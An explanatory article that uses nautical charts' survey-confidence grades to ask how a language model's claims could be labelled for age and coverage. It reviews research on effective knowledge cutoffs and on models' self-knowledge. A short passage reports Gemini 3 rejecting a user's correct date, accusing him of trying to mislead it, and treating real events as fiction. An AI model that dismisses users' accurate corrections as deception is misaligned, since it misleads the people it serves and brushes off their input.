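# Can AI models mark which parts of their knowledge are out of date or thinly covered?

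## What would it mean to label a model's knowledge as charts label their surveys?

A nautical chart shows water depths and hazards, and modern charts also show how good the survey of each area was. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, draw on material of equally uneven age and quality, but they mostly state old, rare and well-established facts in the same confident tone. Researchers have looked for ways to grade each claim in a model's answer, meaning each statement that a reader can check separately. Charts offer a worked-out pattern for such grades, and the comparison shows what a model's labels would have to report.

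National hydrographic offices piece each nautical chart together from surveys of different ages and methods. According to the Commonwealth of Australia's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on paper charts, surveyors before the 1940s fixed position by sextant and measured depth with a weighted line. Their soundings can be several hundred metres out of place, and they could easily miss a rock between two lines of soundings. Modern multibeam echo sounders cover nearly all the seabed in the area being surveyed. Busy shipping routes get new surveys fairly often, but charts of remote waters may still rely on the old ones.

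To show the difference, the office gives each area a zone of confidence (ZOC) grade, called CATZOC on electronic charts. The grades run from A1 (best) through A2, B and C to D, with U for unassessed areas. The International Hydrographic Organization (IHO), which sets the standards, bases the grade on position accuracy, depth accuracy and how thoroughly the surveyors searched the seabed. An area must meet all the conditions for a grade to receive it. The tolerances below come from IHO's *Guidelines and Recommendations for Hydrographic Offices for the Allocation of CATZOC/QOBD Values* (2025), with the depth error calculated for a charted depth of 20 metres.

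| Grade | Depth tolerance | At 20 m | Position tolerance | Search of the seabed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.5 m + 1% of depth | ±0.7 m | 5 m + 5% of depth | Full; significant features found and measured |
| A2 | 1.0 m + 2% of depth | ±1.4 m | 20 m | Full; significant features found and measured |
| B | 1.0 m + 2% of depth | ±1.4 m | 50 m | Partial; uncharted dangers unlikely but possible |
| C | 2.0 m + 5% of depth | ±3.0 m | 500 m | Partial; expect depth anomalies |
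| D | Worse than C | Over 3.0 m | Worse than C | Partial; expect large anomalies |
| U | Unassessed | – | – | – |

Where the chart shows a depth of 20 metres, the error in an A1 area is 0.5 + 0.01 × 20 = 0.7 metres, so the true depth should lie between 19.3 and 20.7 metres. In a C area the error is 2 + 0.05 × 20 = 3 metres, so the seabed may be only 17 metres down. Leaving tide and waves aside, a ship that reaches 18 metres below the surface would clear the seabed in the A1 area but could run aground in the C area. A2 and B have identical depth tolerances. B allows a larger position error, but the main difference is that it lacks a full search of the seabed. The depths measured in a B area may be just as accurate, but the surveyors could have missed a rock between them.

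IHO acknowledges that the grades give little information about when a survey took place or whether the seabed is stable. It recommends that offices lower a grade by one level for every resurvey cycle they miss. With a four-year cycle, an A2 area would fall to B at the start of the fifth year and to C at the start of the ninth. After an earthquake or a typhoon, the grade should change to U until the area is resurveyed. But Australia, Brazil, Denmark, Finland, France and India told IHO in 2021 and 2022 that they did not lower grades with time.

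None of this makes a poor survey better. In IHO's *New guide on accuracy of depth information in Electronic Navigational Charts*, Rogier Broekman, who led the group behind the mariners' handbook S-67, describes good data quality as a matter of the user being well informed about how good the data are. By that standard an honest D is good quality. (Whether mariners act on the grades is a separate matter.)

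### How a model comes to hold facts

A language model is a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, which start out random. Training uses an enormous body of text split into tokens, each a word or part of one. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a program adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually follows more probable. Predicting the word after "The capital of France is" gets easier if the weights somehow encode the fact that Paris is the capital, so training pushes them that way without anyone entering the fact. A model's stored knowledge, which researchers also call parametric knowledge, is whatever it can answer from its weights alone, without looking anything up.

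Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, tracked this process in small models trained on invented biographies. The models first learned general statistics, such as how common each employer is. Their learning then stalled for a period that grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the data. After that, they began to link particular facts to particular names, and at the same point they became overconfident about people who were not in the training text. If large models behave in the same way, a confident tone is not evidence that the model has stored the fact it states.

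A model also does not store its knowledge in a table, where each fact could have its date in the next column. One sign of this, from research reviewed in *The Future of Facts* (2026), is that further training on a statement of the form "A is B" does not teach a model that B is A.

 

Zucchet and colleagues liken training to lossy compression, which shrinks a file by discarding detail. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured a model's capacity at about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained models on random strings, which contain no general pattern to learn, so a model could predict them only by memorising them. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits from this and earlier work. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, about 7 terabytes. At that rate,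 its parameters could hold about 3.6 gigabytes, or roughly one part in two thousand. The comparison is rough, since text is repetitive and the experiments stopped at 1.5 billion parameters, but the model still has to lose a great deal of detail.

Developers often remove dates and sources from documents before training. Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) point out in *MAPLE* that documents are commonly reduced to plain text, which removes the web address, and that this address can reveal the outlet and the country. They trained models on news articles with the address, country and continent at the start of each one. Then they asked questions whose answers differ by country, such as when the school year starts, and counted how often a model's preference shifted correctly for both countries in a pair. All the models received the country along with the question. Keeping the metadata in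 training raised the rate modestly, from 6.0% to 7.8% in models with 1 billion parameters and from 21.4% to 24.1% in models with 3 billion. The researchers suggest that publication dates could help in the same way, but they did not test this.

A date may of course stand in the text itself. Whether the model learns to use it then depends on whether it helps prediction. Zhao and Zhu (2026), in *Specialists Learn Faster*, gave small models yearly records of 25,000 invented people, some of whose details changed between 2000 and 2024. They express the value of knowing the year as

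lowest loss without the year − lowest loss with the year = MI(V; Y | I)

Loss is the prediction error that training tries to reduce. The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much knowing the year Y helps predict the value V (an employer, say) once the person and the attribute, together I, are fixed. With the records in chronological order, this quantity was close to zero because neighbouring records of one person nearly always gave the same employer, and the models retained mostly the latest values. In shuffled order, records from 2005 and 2020 could appear close together with different employers. Only the year could then determine which was right, so the models learned to answer by year. Models therefore lose dates partly because of how developers prepare and order the text.

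Retrieval, by contrast, leaves the model's weights unchanged. The system fetches documents when a question is asked and gives them to the model to answer from. A fetched page can include its address and date, which the system can copy into a label instead of estimating them. But as Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) note in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, the model is not guaranteed to rely on the fetched text. An answer may cite today's page and still come from stored knowledge.

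### Four things a label could report

A label could report how recent a claim is, where it came from, how likely it is to be right, or how well the training text covered its subject. The everyday word "reliable" doesn't distinguish between these, and charts have reported different ones over time. Admiralty (2023), the UK Hydrographic Office's publishing arm, says that older paper charts carried a source diagram showing when and how each survey was done, and mariners drew their own conclusions from it. The ZOC grade gives mariners a conclusion but omits most of the survey history behind it.

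Suppose thousands of news reports name a country's prime minister, who resigns a month after a model's training text ends. The model will probably give the old name, because the coverage was excellent and the sources were sound. The name is now a stale fact, meaning one that was true when the text was written but has since changed. Now suppose a village elects a mayor a week before the text ends, and one local paper prints a notice. The mayor's name is about as recent as a model's stored knowledge can be, but it has thin coverage, meaning the subject appeared so rarely in the text that the model's answers about it are unreliable.

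Anyone who has the training text can at least measure how well it covers a fact. *LMEnt* (2025) counts the passages in which a fact's subject and its answer appear together. This count is an imperfect guide to what a model retains, since the paper's models forgot some facts with more than a thousand such passages and learned some with ten or fewer.

Provenance is the record of which source a claim came from and when that source was written. It can be wrong even when the claim is right. *Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) notes that models can answer a question correctly and still invent the citation. A model can also correctly cite a newspaper that got the story wrong.

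A probability alone doesn't show the reader why a claim is uncertain. Two claims may each deserve 60%, one because it names the holder of an office that changes hands often and the other because hardly anyone has written about its subject. A quick search for this week's news would probably settle the first claim but might turn up nothing on the second, for which the reader needs a specialist source.

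### Measuring whether a label is any good

A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches its accuracy. If it marks 100 claims at 80% and 80 of them are true, it is calibrated at that level; if only 60 are true, it is overconfident by 20 points. A chart's depth tolerances can be tested the same way. The IHO sets them at the 95% level, so a more exact resurvey of an A1 area should find at least about 95 in 100 charted depths within tolerance.

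Calibration alone is easy to achieve and can be useless. A model that is right on 70% of all claims could mark every one of them 70%, which is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone find the errors. AUROC measures how well a signal separates two groups, here true and false claims. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen true claim scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. Suppose three true claims score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two false ones score 0.6 and 0.3. There are six ways to pair a true claim with a false one, and the true claim scores higher in all but the pair of 0.4 and 0.6. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model that marks everything 70% gets 0.5, because every pair ties.

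Scores can also lose their calibration while the AUROC stays the same. Halving all five scores doesn't change their order, so the AUROC is unchanged, but the average stated confidence drops from 60% to 30% while 60% of the claims are still true. Readers need a high AUROC to choose which claim to check first, and calibration to decide whether a stated confidence of 80% is safe enough.

### The missing survey records

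A hydrographic office grades a chart using evidence from outside the chart. It compares the survey's accuracy and coverage with the standard, lowers the grade if making the chart reduced precision, and reviews the grade later. The International Hydrographic Organization also has rules for old surveys with incomplete records. These surveys get a C or worse if the surveyors used a single-beam echo sounder, and a D or worse if they worked before such instruments came into use. The office can therefore identify where its knowledge of the seabed may be poor, and why.

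A trained model has no such file. Its developer may still have the training text, but the model answers from its weights. Without outside evidence, any grade it gives a claim has to come from the same weights as the claim itself. Those weights keep some trace of the training history. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) trained a model with 1 billion parameters on six sets of facts, one after another. They then used probes, small classifiers that read a property from a model's internal activations, to distinguish early material from late with about 90% accuracy. But the probes recovered the order of training, not the date of the text. A 1998 newspaper that came last in training could look like the model's newest material.

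## Where does a model's knowledge end in time?

A model's stated cutoff is the date its developer publishes as the end of its training data or knowledge. Its effective cutoff is the date at which tests show its knowledge of a particular subject or source ends. The two dates often differ, and one model can have effective cutoffs years apart for different sources it learned from.

### What developers publish

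Most developers give one date per model. Google puts a knowledge cutoff on each model's page, according to the compilation *LLM knowledge cutoff dates*, and OpenAI publishes one for its models. But *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers can mean different things by "knowledge cutoff". The date may cover only pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and leave out data the developer added later. Some model families, such as Mistral's, had no explicit date.

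Anthropic publishes two cutoff dates for its models. Its *Models overview* (May 2026) describes the reliable knowledge cutoff as the date through which a model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". The training data cutoff is the end of the wider range of data used in training.

| Model | Reliable knowledge cutoff | Training data cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | January 2025 | July 2025 |
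| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | August 2025 | January 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | January 2026 | January 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5 | May 2026 | May 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | June 2026 |

For Sonnet 4.6 the two dates are five months apart, so October 2025 falls inside its training data but outside the period that Anthropic calls reliable. The dates are the same for the newer models in the table, as on Anthropic's developer pages *Claude Opus 5* and *Claude Fable 5.1*.

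Anthropic's current models are Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, according to *Which Claude model should you build with?* (Osmani, 2026) on Anthropic's developer blog. By October 2026, Anthropic's *Models overview* listed only one cutoff date per model, June 2026 for the first three, and referred developers to another page for the pair of dates. *Claude Fable 5.2* (TrustList, 2026), a software directory entry, gives the same date for Fable 5.2.

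Giving both a training data cutoff and a reliable cutoff is more informative than giving one date, but the two are easy to mix up. Anthropic's help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists August 2025 as the end of Sonnet 4.6's training data, but the developer documentation gives that date as the model's reliable cutoff. For Haiku 4.5, the help page lists July 2025, which is its training data cutoff (its reliable cutoff is February 2025). A customer who compares the two models on that page is therefore comparing a reliable cutoff with a training data cutoff.

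### Which version of a page does the model know best?

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, worked out a way to date a model's knowledge of one source at a time. It uses the fact that a model predicts text better if it has seen that text, or something close to it, in training. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Here p₁ to p_N are the probabilities that the model gave to the N tokens in the text. If it gave the tokens of a two-token text probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the perplexity is (1/16)^(−1/2) = 4, the same as if it had chosen each time among four equally likely tokens.

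Imagine a town's Wikipedia article that named one mayor until 2019 and another afterwards. If most copies in the training text carry the first name, the model will tend to give that name a higher probability, and the older version of the article will have the lower perplexity. Cheng and colleagues applied this idea in five steps:

1. They collected 5,000 of the most heavily edited Wikipedia articles, with a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023.
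2. They measured a model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of each version.
3. For each month, they discarded the highest and lowest 2.5% of the results and averaged the rest.
4. They rescaled the monthly averages P to run from 0 to 1, using (P − lowest P) / (highest P − lowest P).
5. They took the month that scored 0, where the model predicted the articles best, as its effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

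The low point is not always sharp, so they treat the result as a spread of dates around that month.

News articles rarely change after publication, so for these the researchers compared different articles from successive months. They used 500 *New York Times* articles per month from January 2016 to July 2020. They already knew that the web data of the models they tested ended in 2020, and the method recovered that date, with perplexity rising early that year.

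Three early open models, GPT-Neo, GPT-J and Pythia, had their lowest perplexity on Wikipedia articles as they stood in March 2020. They were trained on the Pile, a public collection of text that includes a copy of Wikipedia from that month. Surprisingly, RedPajama best matched the articles as they stood in 2019, although its developers included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023. FalconRW's developers left out wikipedia.org, but the model still best matched the January 2020 versions because its training text contained copies of the articles from other sites.

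To find out why, Cheng and colleagues searched nearly 4 trillion tokens of training text for copies of the articles and matched each copy to the monthly version it most resembled. One cause was old material in new web crawls. Developers take much of their text from Common Crawl, a public archive that periodically copies many web pages. A crawl from 2023 also picks up pages that nobody has changed for years, including outdated copies of Wikipedia articles.

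The other cause was imperfect removal of duplicates. Developers try to delete repeated text, but their programs can miss copies that differ slightly. Suppose the training text has one 2023 copy of an article and six copies from 2018 and 2019, each with a sentence or two changed. A program that deletes only exact repeats keeps all seven, so the older versions outnumber the newer one six to one.

Larger models did not have later cutoffs. Within both the Pythia family, with up to 12 billion parameters, and the LLaMA family, with up to 65 billion, the larger models reached their low points at the same date as the smaller ones. This would be expected if the cause lies in the data.

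RedPajama's best match is in 2019, but its training text also included the newer articles from 2023, and it may well answer some questions from them. Perplexity also depends on every word of an article's opening, including its style and formatting, so it is indirect evidence of which facts the model would give in an answer.

### Where do answers about the news stop?

Cheng and colleagues' method needs the model's token probabilities, which in practice limits it to open models. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) ask the model questions instead. They gathered about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and grouped them by story. An AI model then drafted about 8,400 questions, and the researchers picked 1,713 of them by hand, about seven for each week.

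The researchers used only questions that nobody could reliably have answered before the news broke. They asked who was shot dead outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024, for example, but rejected a question about the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021 because the holiday always falls on 5 May. They told each model to write "I don't know" rather than speculate. A second AI model scored the answers from 0 to 2 by how well they matched the reference answer. On 500 questions, its scores agreed closely with those of two human annotators (Cohen's kappa of 0.81 and 0.83, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

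With the scores in order of event date, there should be a sudden drop where the training data end. The researchers locate it with an algorithm called PELT, which divides the series into stretches and represents each by its average. It looks for the division with the lowest total cost:

cost = deviation of scores from the average of their stretch + penalty × number of breaks

The penalty keeps the algorithm from adding a break at every small fluctuation. For example, suppose the scores are 2, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0, and deviation is the sum of squared differences from the average, a common choice. Without a break, the average is 1 and every score differs from it by 1, so the deviation is 6. A break in the middle reduces the deviation to 0 but incurs the penalty, so the algorithm adds the break if the penalty is below 6. A longer series can have several breaks.

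The table gives four of the results, with the declared cutoffs as Pęzik and colleagues report them.

| Model | Declared cutoff | Detected breaks | Average score before first break (0–2) | Refusals after last break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 (xAI) | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 | 1.67 | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 | 1.25 | 95% |
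| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | August 2024 | February 2023, May 2024 | 1.11 | 46% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI) | July 2024 | September 2023 | 0.72 | 32% |

For Grok-4, the declared date holds up well. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, has three different cutoffs. OpenAI declared July 2024, according to Pęzik and colleagues, but the model's average score falls from 0.72 to 0.19 ten months earlier, in September 2023. When the researchers asked the model for its cutoff, it answered September 2021. It still attempted about two thirds of the questions after that drop, mostly without success, so its users would often get a wrong answer with no warning.

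The September 2023 date is less certain than it looks. The model did poorly even on earlier news, which leaves a smaller drop to detect. The questions also come from eleven American and British news outlets, so they don't test whether the model has later knowledge of other subjects, such as programming.

Claude Sonnet 4's average score has two breaks. It falls from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and then to 0.05 in December 2024. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the developer first trained the model on data up to early 2023 and then on a more limited selection of newer text. But Kimi K2, Gemma 3 27B and two Mistral models also have a break in February 2023, within a week of Claude's first, and four companies are unlikely to have ended a stage of training in the same week. The cause may instead be the benchmark's questions or web text that all four companies used.

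### Why the last months are thin

PELT represents a model's knowledge as a series of steps, but the decline is often gradual because people keep writing about an event for years. Suppose 1,000 web pages mention an election in its first month, and 100 more appear every month after that. A model whose data end one month after the election has 1,000 pages to learn from, while one whose data end five years after it has 6,900. The last months before any cutoff are therefore thinly covered, even when the developer has collected everything available.

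In *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs & Pre-training Timelines*, the engineer Shankar (2026) turned Wikipedia's lists of daily events into a quiz with eight options per question and tracked each model's error rate by date. Errors rose gradually around the end of the training data. He attributes the gradual rise to the small share of recent events in the training text and to models' ability to guess some events that happen shortly after their data end. He therefore takes the midpoint of the rise as the effective cutoff.

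For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the midpoint agreed with the published date. Opus 5 was the exception. Both of its published dates are May 2026, but in Shankar's quiz it seemed to know no more than models with a January 2026 cutoff. A check on software version numbers gave the same result. Shankar calls his findings estimates, and a quiz on other subjects might find later knowledge. Still, they are a reason for caution about the newer Claude models, because each model's two published dates are identical, which could suggest that its knowledge is equally good right up to the end.

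### Newer facts from later training

After pretraining, developers train a model further on smaller datasets, such as selected texts, sample answers and people's ratings of answers. Much of this material can be newer than the pretraining text. If an annotator's example mentions the result of last month's election, the model may learn that result and almost nothing else about that month.

Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Opus 5, a type of document that EU law requires, reports that the company collected some training data as late as July 2026, the month of the model's release and two months after its published cutoff. The training data include preference data and conversations from users who had agreed to this use. But text can be much older than its collection date. Part of the data comes from physical texts, and a book that Anthropic acquired in July could be decades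 old.

Paleka and colleagues describe a possible sign that GPT-4o's knowledge extends past its stated cutoff of October 2023. They asked the August 2024 version when Biden had met Xi in 2023, and it replied that there was no public record of a meeting. When they added an instruction that its knowledge ended in November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. The official announcement came on 8 November, after the stated cutoff, but the press was already discussing a November visit in October, so the researchers accept that the model may have guessed.

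Whether or not it was a guess, the first reply depended on the cutoff the model assumed, which complicates tests that rely on answers. In LLMLagBench, the same version of GPT-4o has its break on 29 October 2023, almost exactly at its stated cutoff, and it refused 99% of the questions about later events. A model that refuses nearly every question about events after its stated cutoff will produce a break there whether or not it has stored later facts, so Pęzik and colleagues count refusals separately.

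A chatbot can also give recent facts that are not in its weights, because developers sometimes include news in the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before each conversation. Willison (2026) quotes a notice in Opus 5's system prompt about US export controls that interrupted access to two Claude models in June 2026. According to the notice, that text is Claude's only source of information about these events. Anyone who mistook such an answer for stored knowledge would estimate too late a cutoff for the model's knowledge.

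Paleka and colleagues advise forecasting researchers to allow a few months after the stated cutoff before assuming a model has no knowledge of an event. The release date is a firmer limit, because most developers do not change a model's weights after release.

### A date for each subject

A single cutoff date reveals little about how current a model's knowledge of each subject is. A more useful label would show, for each subject, how accuracy declines towards the present. The test would have to suit the source. For a tax code, which legislators keep revising, it would need to identify which version the model reproduces. Cheng and colleagues imagine a person who takes tax advice from a model with a stated cutoff of 2023, although its knowledge of the code dates from 2022. For news, the test would need to identify when the model stops giving correct answers.

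Such a label would need far more questions than LLMLagBench has. Its seven questions a week, divided among ten subjects, leave about three per subject each month, so one lucky guess would raise a subject's accuracy for that month by 33 percentage points. A developer would have to write many more questions or accept dates to the nearest half-year. Separate dates for each country would multiply the work again.

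Even a rough cutoff date could help users. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B whether a blood lead level of 15 micrograms per decilitre in factory workers called for action. The model's answer relied on older, less protective American thresholds and gave no sign that its information might be out of date. The EU had adopted that level as its limit in February 2024, four months after the model's probable cutoff of October 2023. A note that the model's knowledge of workplace health rules ended in late 2023 would have given the user a reason to look for newer rules.

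## Does a model know where its own knowledge ends?

If a model could identify its effective cutoff, it could warn users when a question involved later events. Most models give a cutoff date when asked, but the date is often wrong. Their reports of whether they know individual facts are more informative, though one leading model reported not knowing many facts that it could state correctly.

### Why models misreport their own cutoffs

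People wrote a model's training text before the model existed, so the text can't include that model's cutoff. It does include a lot about earlier models, often with their cutoffs, and a model may repeat one of those dates as its own. For example, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which ran early versions of ChatGPT, had a stated cutoff of September 2021. When Pęzik and colleagues asked other models for their cutoffs, GPT-OSS-120B, OpenChat 3.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash also gave September 2021, although Gemini gave 2023 as well. Yet Gemini did well on their questions about news up to June 2024.

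Of the 23 models in the comparison that have a published cutoff date, 17 named an earlier date, six named the same month and none named a later one. Copying from older text would produce this pattern. So would thin coverage of the last months before a cutoff, because a model trained on little text about a period is less likely to treat that period as part of its training data.

Giving the official cutoff date doesn't prove that a model knows where its knowledge ends. Llama 3.3 70B gives December 2023, the date its developer Meta published, but its scores drop sharply on questions about news from September 2023 onward. Meta may have trained it to give the official date.

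### Supplying both dates in the prompt

Even a correct cutoff is not enough for a model to work out how old a fact is. It also needs the current date, which isn't in its weights and has to come from the conversation. If a model's knowledge ends in May 2026, its newest facts are a month old in June 2026 and two years old in May 2028, and without the date it can't distinguish the two situations.

Developers therefore put both dates in the system prompt. According to Anthropic's *System Prompts*, Claude's website and mobile apps supply the current date at the start of every conversation. *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the Indonesian edition of that page, includes an Opus 5 prompt dated 9 November 2026 that gives the end of May 2026 as the cutoff for the model's reliable knowledge. Under this prompt, the model should answer as a well-informed person from that month would if talking to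 someone from the present. For current officeholders, it should give its latest information, note that this may be outdated and suggest a web search. If a user mentions a later event that the model can't check, it should neither confirm nor deny it. The prompt also notes that earlier messages in the same conversation may correctly give a different cutoff, because users can switch models midway.

These instructions can mislead the model if the dates in them are wrong. If Shankar's estimate of a January 2026 cutoff for Opus 5 is right, the prompt leads the model to assume its training covers four months that it doesn't. The prompt also doesn't apply to the API, the interface through which other companies' software uses Claude, so those companies have to supply the current date themselves.

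Sometimes a date is not enough, and the developer has to state the fact. Paleka and colleagues note that a former system prompt for Claude reportedly told the model that Donald Trump was president and was inaugurated on 20 January 2025. According to Willison, Anthropic needed this line because the model had stored the fact that Trump falsely claimed to have won the 2020 election, which led it to deny that he was president. Anthropic dropped the line for Opus 4.7, whose reliable knowledge runs to January 2026.

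When the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 in November 2025, a day before its release, he could not at first convince it that the year was 2025. Its pretraining data ended in 2024 and it initially had no internet access, according to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*. The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* reports that the model rejected his repeated attempts to prove the date and suggested that he was trying to mislead it. It accepted the date only after a Google search.

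Other users had similar experiences. In a post on Google's developer forum, *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a programmer describes the model attributing dates in 2025 to a faulty system clock. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reports that when Gemini 3 was asked to edit nonfiction about recent events, the summary of its reasoning called the material a "purely fictional scenario". These anecdotes don't show how often this happens, but they do show that a model can be given the correct date and still reject it in favour of what its training text suggests.

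### Comparing knowledge with claims of knowledge

*LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested self-knowledge one fact at a time. The motivation was backtests, in which researchers ask a model to predict past share prices or inflation figures and score the predictions against what happened. A backtest can't measure forecasting skill if the model has already stored the outcomes. Researchers could remove those outcomes from the test if the model reliably reported which ones it had stored.

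Their benchmark, FinDendro, has 2,226 dated facts about the United States from 1999 to 2026. They comprise 1,353 monthly economic figures, 540 month-end share prices and 333 monthly outcomes for the Federal Reserve's interest rate (raised, lowered or unchanged). The researchers scored answers against the figure first published, so later revisions don't matter. They turned each fact into four separate multiple-choice prompts. For US inflation in June 2023, the possible values were 2.8%, 3.0%, 3.2% and 3.4%, and the prompts were as follows:

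1. The value prompt asks what inflation was and offers the four values.
2. The recall prompt asks the model to recall the figure. Each value now appears twice, once with "I know this value" and once as a guess by a model that does not know, which makes eight options.
3. The prediction prompt asks the model to predict the figure. Each value again appears twice, once as an outcome the model already knows and once as a prediction of an unknown outcome.
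4. The dated prompt repeats the prediction prompt but tells the model to assume that today is 31 May 2023 and answer accordingly.

The right answer is 3.0%. If a model picks 3.0% in the first prompt but marks its answer as a guess in the second, it has disclaimed a fact it got right.

A model could get many of these facts right without having stored them, because economic figures often change little from month to month. The researchers therefore counted a numerical fact towards knowledge only if repeating the previous month's value would lead to the wrong option. For example, inflation was 4.0% in May 2023. A model that repeated that figure for June would pick the nearest option, 3.4%, and be wrong, so the June figure counts. This control removed 47% of the numerical facts and left 1,007.

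The Federal Reserve left its rate unchanged in 78% of the months, so a model could get 78% by always choosing that answer. To prevent this, the researchers calculated accuracy separately for rises, cuts and unchanged rates and averaged the three. Always choosing "unchanged" then scores (100% + 0% + 0%) / 3, or one third. With four options for each numerical fact and three for each rate decision, the score expected by chance is

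(1,007 × 1/4 + 333 × 1/3) / 1,340 ≈ 0.27

The table gives results for the four larger models. The accuracy figures come from the value prompt and the claims from the recall prompt.

| Model | Correct | Claims to know | Correct where it claims to know | Correct where it disclaims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
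| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |

GPT-5 answered 76% of the controlled facts correctly but claimed to know only 38%. It was right on 61% of the facts it said it didn't know, more than twice the rate expected by chance. Two smaller Qwen models erred the other way. They claimed to know about 70% of the facts, but their accuracy was only 36% to 37%.

The first two columns overstate the under-claiming, however. Accuracy covers the 1,340 controlled facts, but the claims cover all 2,226. A breakdown elsewhere in the paper implies that GPT-5 claimed to know about 45% of the controlled facts. Some correct answers are also lucky guesses. If a model knows a share k of the facts and guesses the rest at chance, then

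accuracy = k + (1 − k) × 0.27

For GPT-5, 0.76 = k + (1 − k) × 0.27 gives k ≈ 0.67. On this rough estimate, GPT-5 knew 67% of the controlled facts and claimed to know 45%, so it still clearly under-claimed. Llama knew about 22% and claimed 52%. The gap nearly disappears for the other two models. DeepSeek knew 37% and claimed 36%, and GPT-4o knew 32% and claimed 29%.

A model can claim to know about as many facts as it does know and still be wrong about which ones. DeepSeek was wrong on 35% of the facts it claimed to know and right on 48% of those it said it didn't know. The two kinds of error were evidently similar in number, so the totals matched.

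Still, all four models were more accurate on facts they claimed to know than on facts they disclaimed. Part of this gap comes from the date, since accuracy falls and claims of knowledge become less frequent after a model's cutoff. When Qian and colleagues compared facts from the same period, the gap was 39 percentage points for GPT-4o, 28 for Llama, 18 for GPT-5 and 8 for DeepSeek, and none of the 95% confidence intervals included zero. For GPT-5 the gap was 34 points before this correction, so the date accounts for nearly half of it.

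A reader could therefore trust GPT-5 a good deal when it said it knew a fact, but would learn much less when it said it did not. Within the period its knowledge covers, it said it did not know 46% of the controlled facts, yet it got 75% of those right. For later facts, it almost always said it did not know, and its accuracy fell to 33%.

### When the claims stop

Qian and colleagues also estimated when each model's knowledge ends and when its claims of knowledge end. They took a model's accuracy on facts from 2015 to 2020 as its normal level and set a threshold halfway between that and chance:

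threshold = chance + ½ × (normal accuracy − chance)

If normal accuracy is 67%, the threshold would be 47%, halfway between 27% and 67%. The model's knowledge ends with the last quarter in which its accuracy, averaged over two quarters, stays above that threshold. Its claims to knowledge end with the last quarter in which it makes them at more than half its normal rate.

For GPT-5, both ended in the third quarter of 2024, which matches OpenAI's stated cutoff of September 2024. When asked directly, the model gave October 2024. GPT-5 therefore identified the end of its knowledge almost exactly, even though it was unreliable about which facts it had stored.

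Llama's knowledge of economic figures ended in the second quarter of 2021, but its responses still indicated knowledge of figures from the next seven quarters, up to early 2023. Someone who asked for a figure from 2022 could easily have received an answer that was presented as known but was no better than chance.

One possible reason is that Llama's claims depend on how much it knows about a period in general. In Pęzik and colleagues' test, the same model did well on news up to February 2023, close to where its claims about financial facts stop. It may have stored plenty about 2022 without storing that year's inflation figures. A single example can't establish this, but the explanation would fit the finding that a model's effective cutoff varies by subject.

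The estimates depend partly on the thresholds the researchers chose. When they lowered the thresholds from one half to one third, the period Llama claimed to know about still ended six or seven quarters after its actual knowledge did. For GPT-4o, that gap grew from one quarter to six, so its apparent accuracy about its own cutoff may be due to the choice of thresholds.

### Should a model claim to know a share price?

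GPT-5 understated its knowledge most for share prices. It claimed to know only 5% of the prices but picked the right one 59% of the time. For example, it said it didn't know Intel's closing price for January 2021, then correctly guessed $55.51.

Whether this is an error depends on what "I know this value" means. The options for each numerical fact are about one typical monthly change apart. Someone who remembered only that Intel traded in the mid-fifties in early 2021 could pick 55.51 if the other prices were several dollars away, and still truthfully say they didn't know the price to the cent. If GPT-5 had claimed to know every share price, it would have chosen the wrong answer for about 41% of them. It may have claimed knowledge only when it was nearly certain, which would also explain why it was right on 95% of the facts it claimed to know.

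The results for the Federal Reserve's decisions support this reading. For these, a model only has to know whether the rate rose, fell or stayed the same, and in all four models the share of decisions they claimed to know was much closer to the share they got right. But caution can't explain Llama's results on economic figures. It claimed to know 53% of them and got 32% right, which is not far above chance.

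GPT-5's denial that it knows the price is reasonable caution for a person who wants to use the price, but a serious error for a researcher running a backtest, who would then mistake a stored outcome for a forecast. A choice between "I know" and "I do not know" can't serve both people, but an answer such as "about 55 dollars, 60% confident" would be useful to both.

### The effect of a declared date

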